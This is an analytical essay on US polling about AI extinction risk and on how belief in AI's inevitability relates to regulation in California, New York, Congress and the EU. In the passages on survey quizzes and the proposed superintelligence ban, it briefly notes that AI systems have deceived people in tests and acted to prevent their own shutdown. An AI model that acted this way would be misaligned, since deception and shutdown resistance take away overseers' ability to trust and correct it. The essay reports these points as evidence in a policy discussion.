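*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. The headline goes further than the survey, because Politico asked about likelihood, not fear. The 17% who were "almost certain" are also hard to interpret, because someone may be almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, in the sense that nothing rules it out, and still doubt that it will.

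On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The most detailed questions came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which add up to the 73% in its headline. A larger majority, 86%, would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac also offered four answers on how American AI companies should handle their pace, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other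 two answers or none.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

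The race argument seems less persuasive to voters than to politicians. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, registered voters chose between a careful approach that managed the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). But hardly anyone objects to being careful, and the result might have been closer if the careful option had mentioned that China could take the lead.

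People also seem to believe the industry's warnings without trusting the industry. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders' talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Why support for a pause ranges from 30% to 64%

In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of American adults support an immediate pause, more than twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll the following year. The figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) by the polling firm Bryson Gillette. The institute published the results days before its statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Most of the gap between the two polls probably comes from the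 answers respondents could choose from.

| Poll | Answer | Alternatives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Pause at once until AI is proven safe | None; people rated each policy separately | 64% |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI is now advanced enough to pause development | Keep building because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Three others, including slowing down | 30% |

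In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose "slow down". Without that option, they would have had to answer differently, and fewer than four in ten of them would have needed to choose "stop" to bring its total to Politico's 48%. So the same public could have produced both results in the same month.

Rating policies one at a time inflates support further, because respondents don't have to choose between them. Among Bryson Gillette's respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

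The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, avoided this problem by making voters choose between policies. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative offered in June, while having no regulation always lost. Overriding the states' AI laws was the least popular proposal. The group's choice of alternatives could have favored its own position, but the result agrees with Quinnipiac's 86%. Rules that companies must meet were more popular than a halt in every one of these polls that asked about both.

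A poll question can also create some of the concern it measures. Before giving their opinions, Bryson Gillette's respondents read that many researchers expected superhuman AI to follow quickly once AI matched human experts, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". Respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about AI were less likely than others to have thought about its long-term effects, but 70% of them said they were concerned about those effects. A worry that someone first puts into words for a pollster can be sincere, but it probably influences their vote less than one they would have raised themselves.

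The Future of Life Institute presents extinction as one of the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, but the six reasons respondents judged all scored within five points of each other. Among respondents, 66% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, the same share as for losing control of AI. The lowest-scoring reason, that AI would transform human society and values, got 61%. This narrow range suggests a general unease about AI more than a particular fear of extinction. Oddly, 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. Some of them may have misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad.

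When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% of respondents chose people and 33% chose autonomous agents. This fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. It does not conflict with the 73% who were concerned about survival, since a person can worry about both. Misuse might also cause extinction, so choosing it does not necessarily mean dismissing that risk.

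### What has changed since 2023

Americans wanted AI to slow down well before the alarm of September 2026. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* found strong support in 2023 for regulating AI and slowing it down, and more concern about AI than in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

It is harder to tell whether fear of extinction has grown. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found 46% of American adults at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher, but Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with. Because the polls asked different questions, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from people changing their minds.

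Where pollsters have repeated a question, the big change came before September. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. At the end of September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, the figure was 53%.

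Worry about jobs seems to account for part of the earlier rise. Over the same period, the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*. The Bentley-Gallup survey found that attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. The change was largest among young adults, including in their views on jobs.

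Opinion on the pace of AI also looks steady, but a difference in poll format might be hiding a fall in concern. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. A YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC found 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves room for hardly any unsure respondents. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly", well above AP-NORC's figure.

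In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence stayed at 46%. Trump returned to office and embraced the industry during that period, so many people may have been following their party rather than judging the technology. Democrats' and Republicans' views on policy stayed much closer together, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

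### Do people think AI can be stopped?

Few pollsters ask directly whether AI is inevitable. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses one survey that came close. Between May and July 2023, it asked 1,099 American adults whether governments have the power to regulate the development of AI. The researchers scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and report a mean of 4.84 and a standard deviation of 2.47. Those figures imply that about 52% answered yes, 24% no and 24% not sure. The same people rated their trust in governments, as one part of the system around AI, at an average of only 3.09 out of 7.

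In Bryson Gillette's survey two years later, 67% of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought technical limits or the government would prevent it. In May 2026, CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults, and two-thirds did not expect the federal government to adopt policies that would ensure the appropriate use of AI.

These results suggest that many Americans think governments could control AI but will not. Predicting that they will not is a much weaker claim than saying AI is inevitable. The comparison is rough, since the surveys took place in different years and regulating AI is easier than preventing superintelligence, but it is a reason not to assume the 67% believe AI is unstoppable.

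People can consistently expect a technology and want to delay it. If 67% of adults expect superhuman AI and 64% want an immediate pause, the two groups add up to 131%, so at least 31% must hold both views. They could want a pause to make AI safe and expect someone to build superhuman AI afterward, or they could want a pause but expect not to get one. The survey data don't distinguish between these two groups. In the same survey, 30% of respondents also said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and all of them could in principle belong to the third of adults who did not expect it.

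Two people interviewed for the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll expected AI to keep progressing but reacted differently. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared for his job and mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. He said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, said "the speed doesn't really bother me".

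Some readers of the website Live Science wrote that it was too late to stop AI. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* attributes this view to readers in general, but it comes from comments under a poll, not from the votes. About three-quarters of the 1,787 people who voted wanted to stop or delay AI development. Of all voters, 46% wanted to stop it now and 30% wanted to delay it until developers had proper safeguards. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought AI would never reach the level the poll asked about.

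The votes and comments cannot be taken to represent the public, because Live Science did not choose its respondents at random. They were readers of a science website who opened an article on whether AI might endanger humanity and cared enough to vote. Those who also commented probably cared more. More responses from such readers would not correct this, because the people who did not take part would still be missing.

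### Accepting what seems certain

Opp's remark resembles a habit psychologists have studied for decades. People often come to like an outcome more once they expect it. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this in 2002 with two experiments about events that participants could not control.

In one experiment, shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, 288 Democrats, Republicans and non-partisans read different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Partisans rated the opposing candidate's presidency as more desirable when they had read that he was likely to win, and their own candidate's as less desirable when he seemed likely to lose. Non-partisans showed no such effect. In a second experiment, 203 students judged a rise or fall in tuition fees, and they viewed the change more favourably when it was more likely, but only if it was large. People seem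 to adjust their views in this way when they care about the result, perhaps because it is unpleasant to expect something they hate.

In three field studies published in 2018, Kristin Laurin compared people's attitudes in the days just before a change took effect with their attitudes in the days just after, when they had learned little new about its merits. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles once it was in force. Americans became more positive about Trump's presidency after his inauguration in 2017. Before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers said they did about 15% of their smoking in those places. After the ban, they remembered having done only about 8% of it there.

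The expectation of a change can also have the opposite effect. In 2012 Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some participants that the government was definitely going to lower speed limits in cities, and others that it probably would but that officials might still vote the plan down. Participants who thought the lower limits were certain supported them more than a comparison group did, while those who thought the plan might be rejected supported them less. People seem to defend their freedom when a restriction might not happen, but to have a reason to accept it when it is certain.

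None of these studies was about AI. If the results carried over, people who heard that nothing could stop superintelligence would think better of it, while people who heard that it was likely but avoidable might become more hostile. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to hear one of the two messages, then asking how desirable they found superintelligence. It would also need to ask how certain they thought superintelligence was, because otherwise researchers could use the same psychology to explain either acceptance or resistance after the fact.

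These results may not carry over fully to AI. Laurin's volunteers were reacting to changes that had just become part of their lives, and superintelligence does not exist. A bottle ban is a nuisance at worst, and it would surely be harder to find the good side of a technology that one expects to kill one's family, though people might feel better by lowering their estimate of the danger instead. Partisans in the election experiment adjusted to forecasts that were only probabilities, while people in the speed-limit experiment adjusted only when the change was certain. It is unclear which of these situations the arrival of AI resembles more.

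Bryson Gillette's results show no sign that people are resigning themselves to superhuman AI. Among those who scored highest on its quiz about what AI can do, 77% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, but 72% thought that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should first confirm they could control it and make it safe. Among the lowest scorers, the figures were 54% and 49%. The group most convinced that it was coming was also the most opposed to building it under present conditions. But the two groups differed in education, age and much else, so expecting superhuman AI may still soften some people's opposition to it. The quiz also gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly measured awareness of its dangers.

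The same psychology could help regulators. After San Francisco's bottle ban and Ontario's smoking ban took effect, people warmed to them or played down their burden. If people respond to AI rules the same way, opposition would be strongest while opponents still hoped to defeat the rules.

### Who supports regulation

Bullock and colleagues found that people's view of how dangerous AI is predicted their support for restricting it better than anything else in the study. They measured support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient machines. Age, sex, income, politics and similar characteristics explained only 6% to 8% of the differences between people. Adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46%. With everything else held equal, a person who was one standard deviation more worried was about half a standard deviation more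 supportive of a slowdown and 0.59 standard deviations more supportive of bans. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show that worry causes the support, and people who already dislike AI may agree with any critical statement about it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same link between perceived risk and support for regulation beyond the United States. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Most people in every country agreed that AI needs regulation, and those who knew more about AI or saw it as riskier agreed more strongly.

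They also showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. This makes people weigh one aim against another, unlike a simple question about support. Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of having governments instead of companies in charge. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that voters in the two leading countries will demand a treaty. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results do not show how people would weigh innovation against the risk of extinction.

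The evidence on trust is less consistent. Bullock and colleagues conclude that trust in government increases support for slowing down and banning AI, while trust in AI reduces it. Trust in AI companies reduced support for a slowdown, but had no clear effect on support for bans once the analysis included perceived risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms predicted support for regulation. But they asked only whether AI requires regulation, and someone can agree that it does while opposing a slowdown.

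People who trusted governments more were more supportive of a slowdown only when compared with people who had similar trust in companies and in AI. Without that adjustment, they were less supportive. People who trust governments tend to trust AI companies too. Two of the three questions measuring trust in governments also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust, its effect on support for a slowdown fell by half, from 0.16 to 0.08 of a standard deviation. Part of what looked like trust may therefore have been the belief that regulation can work. If so, people who think governments are powerless over AI may be less willing to support restrictions, though the researchers did not test this.

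Support for regulating AI is also linked to how people judge particular rules. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93% among those who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, and 73% even among those who thought they were too strict. People's views on the strictness of the rules explained about a third of the variation in support, more than any other factor in the study, and fear of losing control of AI largely explained those views. About 70% of respondents said they feared AI would become uncontrollable.

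Only 23% of those interviewed had heard of the EU's rules. Most people who called the rules too lax or too strict were therefore probably expressing a general attitude to AI or to regulation, rather than judging what the law required.

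## How belief in inevitability affects regulation

If members of the public who think governments are powerless over AI are less willing to support restrictions, legislators who think so may be too. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for this effect in six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia. Some hearings covered general rules for AI, and others covered journalism or faked election videos.

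Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as industry, universities or government. She then marked passages of up to six lines in which speakers expressed a shared belief about AI, and grouped the passages by theme. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often stated and senators took up:

- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- AI is inevitable.
- American companies that build AI are promoting the country's values and interests, which Leach calls AI nationalism.

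Senators tended to leave out witnesses' caveats about AI's benefits. Altman hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but said current systems could not do this. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Critics of the industry also stressed the benefits. Russell, who had signed the pause letter, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

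Dally said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers.

Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI or meaningfully shaping it. But Blumenthal was making a forecast, and his complaint about a shortage of law enforcers is hard to read as an argument against laws. About six weeks later, he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced AI. Altman had also suggested a licensing agency at the first hearing. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that three years later, Blumenthal and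 Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. So Blumenthal's pessimism seems to have kept him from supporting a pause, but not from supporting regulation in general. Booker says nothing about a pause in the passage Leach quotes.

Leach also points out that the industry describes AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict rules would stifle it. IBM's Christina Montgomery, for example, asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses, not of the technology itself, so that Congress would not hinder innovation. Leach's criticism is fair when someone makes both claims about the same thing, but the witnesses could answer that nobody can stop AI worldwide, while one country's strict rules can easily drive it elsewhere. Dally seems to have meant something like this, since he also wanted to preserve the American lead. The two claims are then consistent, but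 the case against strict rules depends on rivalry between countries instead of inevitability.

The study is limited by its reliance on one analyst's coding. Leach reports no check by a second coder and does not say how many passages expressed each belief, so readers cannot tell how typical her quotations are. She was also looking for industry influence and regards much of the talk about AI as hype. In her results section, she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight classed only as tech industry and three more as partly tech industry. The senators may also have held these beliefs before any executive testified, so measuring the executives' influence would require comparing what senators said before and after the hearings.

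### Stories about the future

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups of campaigners and thinkers, using one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute represents people worried about extinction, Marc Andreessen's manifesto represents those who want to accelerate AI, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars who study present harms such as bias and surveillance. The paper examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role technology plays, and how much people can still decide.

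Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each group's story makes some policies look sensible and hides others. People who expect a catastrophe favour central control and an international "off switch". Accelerationists see regulation as the danger. DAIR's researchers want communities to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer pragmatic rules that do not depend on any one prediction.

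People who fear different things plausibly want different laws, but the claim that all three groups treat AI's path as predetermined is harder to accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt development, which would make no sense if halting it were impossible. The paper itself says that DAIR does not imagine AI as inevitable. With only one text per group, it also cannot show how common these views are or whether any official acted on them.

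Bareis and Katzenbach compared policy documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Yet they have regulated it very differently. France and Germany are subject to the European Union's AI Act, and since 2023 China has required security assessments for many public chatbots, while the United States has no comprehensive law. If the governments believed what they wrote, the belief left them plenty of room to choose how to regulate AI, though it may have kept all of them from considering a ban.

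### What inevitability would rule out

Suppose that somebody will eventually build superintelligence whatever governments do. That would count against some kinds of regulation much more than others.

| Measure | What it requires | What it could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may build a certain kind of AI | Delay, but not permanent prevention |
| Pause | Developers stop training more capable models for a time | Time to improve safety |
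| Licensing | Developers need permission to train or release a model | Some control over who builds AI and how |
| Testing | Developers or outsiders check models for dangerous abilities | Earlier discovery of faults |
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Better-informed governments and customers |
| Liability | Developers pay for the harm they cause | A financial reason to take care |

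If AI is inevitable, a permanent ban is the only measure in the table whose aim becomes impossible, and even a ban that failed after thirty years might be worthwhile. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable can therefore support all the other measures without contradicting themselves, much as people who cannot prevent earthquakes still have building codes. Kurzweil took this position on nanotechnology in 2000.

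A more extreme believer might say that governments cannot change even when or how AI arrives. A pause would then be useless, and so would licensing if unlicensed developers would build the same systems just as soon. This claim is much stronger than inevitability alone, and it needs evidence about how quickly other developers would build the systems instead. A pause that lasts until developers prove safety could also become a permanent ban if they never do, and a believer in inevitability might expect that to fail too.

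The value of the milder measures also depends on the danger. Disclosure and liability won't help if superintelligence will kill everyone however carefully people build it, but testing and licensing are worthwhile if careful developers can make it safe. Most of the laws that governments have considered are of these milder kinds, so belief in inevitability probably hasn't decided many of them.

### California and New York

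In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down completely, and undergo yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

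Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried that the bill might curtail innovation. Neither objection depends on AI being unstoppable, and Newsom wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe before acting. OpenAI, Google, Meta, investors and several members of Congress from California had lobbied against the bill. Cost and lobbying look like the main reasons for the veto, though outsiders cannot tell how much the lobbying influenced Newsom, who may have agreed with it anyway.

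A year later Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. It omits the earlier bill's requirements for audits and an off switch. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

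New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

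Both states kept disclosure rules but dropped the power to stop a dangerous release, as one would expect if companies resist rules roughly in proportion to how much the rules burden them. Both legislatures had passed the stronger powers and the governors objected, so a belief among legislators that AI is unstoppable is unlikely to explain the change. In New York, a wish to match California's rules also mattered.

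### Who may regulate AI

While states were passing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them from regulating AI. A budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with a national rule is called preemption. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

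The vote exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed and he was going to lose. The idea failed that time, despite the industry's lobbying, because Blackburn feared it would cancel state laws protecting children and musicians, and because many Republican governors and state officials did not want to give up their powers.

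By November, Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach a measure to do this to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the California and New York laws stayed on the books.

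Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the next attempt, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page Great American AI Act would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In exchange, it would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. Labour unions and consumer groups objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although a Democrat had helped to write it. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

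Supporters of preemption mostly argue that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive and would help China. They need only believe that state laws would slow American companies down, not that the laws could stop AI. But this still implies that laws affect how AI develops, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can influence the technology.

### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, goes further than either state law. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control as one of these risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million, or 300 times the maximum for one violation of California's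 SB 53.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Most of these rules would apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Dozens of European companies had asked for a delay, the American government disliked the Act, and European leaders feared falling behind the United States and China.

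Cost and lobbying, and to a lesser extent rivalry, explain this delay well. The delay also did not affect the duties on the most powerful models, which are the part of the Act most relevant to extinction risk. If officials had concluded that frontier AI was beyond anyone's control, those duties would have been the obvious ones to drop.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US administration opposes regulation, yet it has taken the strongest action of any government against a frontier model. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced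 models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

The episode shows that the American government can stop an American company from selling a frontier model. It kept the models off the market for 19 days without a new law. But Anthropic still had the models, and it is not clear that export controls let the government forbid a company to train one. The episode also does not show whether the government could have kept the models off the market for years, or what foreign developers would have done in the meantime.

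Belief in inevitability plainly did not decide the matter. The use of export controls suggests concern about foreign access, which is a form of rivalry, but the deciding reason is hard to identify. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Under a published licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove, and courts could check whether officials applied the law fairly.

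### Bills in Congress

The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation prompted a rush of federal bills. In July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The same day, Obernolte and fellow Republican Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), the act would require independent audits, reports of safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

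OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047, supports the FRONTIER Act, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. The company may have become more worried about its models since 2024, or it may prefer one national law to many state ones, or both. Neither motive shows whether the audits the act would require would work.

Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own AI kill switch bill on 16 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it or on the bills from Sanders and Hawley. Other senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the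 draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most far-reaching bill on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

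The bill would also forbid "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to help design biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions. It covers these precursors because a ban on finished superintelligence alone would come too late. But models have already deceived people in tests, so a strict reading might cover products now on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. Legislators would have to define how much deception, or how much help with a weapon, would trigger the ban.

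| Proposal | Main measures | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| House kill switch bill, July | Power to shut down or restrict risky models | No floor vote by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Audits, incident reports, national standards | No floor vote by mid-September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Safety rules | Sponsors pressing for a vote in September |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill, September | Power to shut AI systems down | No timetable for a vote |
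| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, power to block models, preemption | In negotiation |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Ban, pause, licensing | Unveiled on 23 September |

Many members of Congress wanted to act on AI. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced an appeal to House leaders by members of both parties. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, still expected slow progress. By 28 September, the only AI measure that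 Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity bills, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

This is partly the ordinary difficulty of passing a complicated law weeks before an election. Members also disagreed about preemption, which had defeated earlier bills. But the largest obstacle was probably the president, who gave rivalry as his reason. At the United Nations that week, Trump attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar reported the same objection from people in the technology industry, who did not want a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill only partly answers them, by requiring the new department to seek such an agreement.

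None of these objections depends on AI being unstoppable. The legislators who proposed kill switches clearly think the government could stop at least some systems. Belief in inevitability may discourage members from sponsoring a ban in the first place, an effect that would not appear in voting records. The Sanders and Casar bill is some evidence that this effect has weakened since 2023, when Blumenthal dismissed even a pause.

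### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation put money into the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. On these early figures, opponents of strict rules had about eight times as much money as Anthropic gave, though Public First Action had other donors and hoped to raise at least $50 million.

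Leading the Future named Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, as its first target. Its early advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, rather than his views on AI. This suggests that the group doubted voters would agree with it about AI. However, the result of a race fought this way is weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

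Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). They had campaigned on much else, including the cost of living, so the result was not a referendum on AI. But AI immediately became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" (Hickenlooper's Senate office, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

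Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee, but he did not propose a ban on superintelligence. Giella quotes his view that the American people, "not a small handful of tech leaders", should decide how companies develop AI. By 5 December, Democrats were turning to AI's worst harms more generally, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

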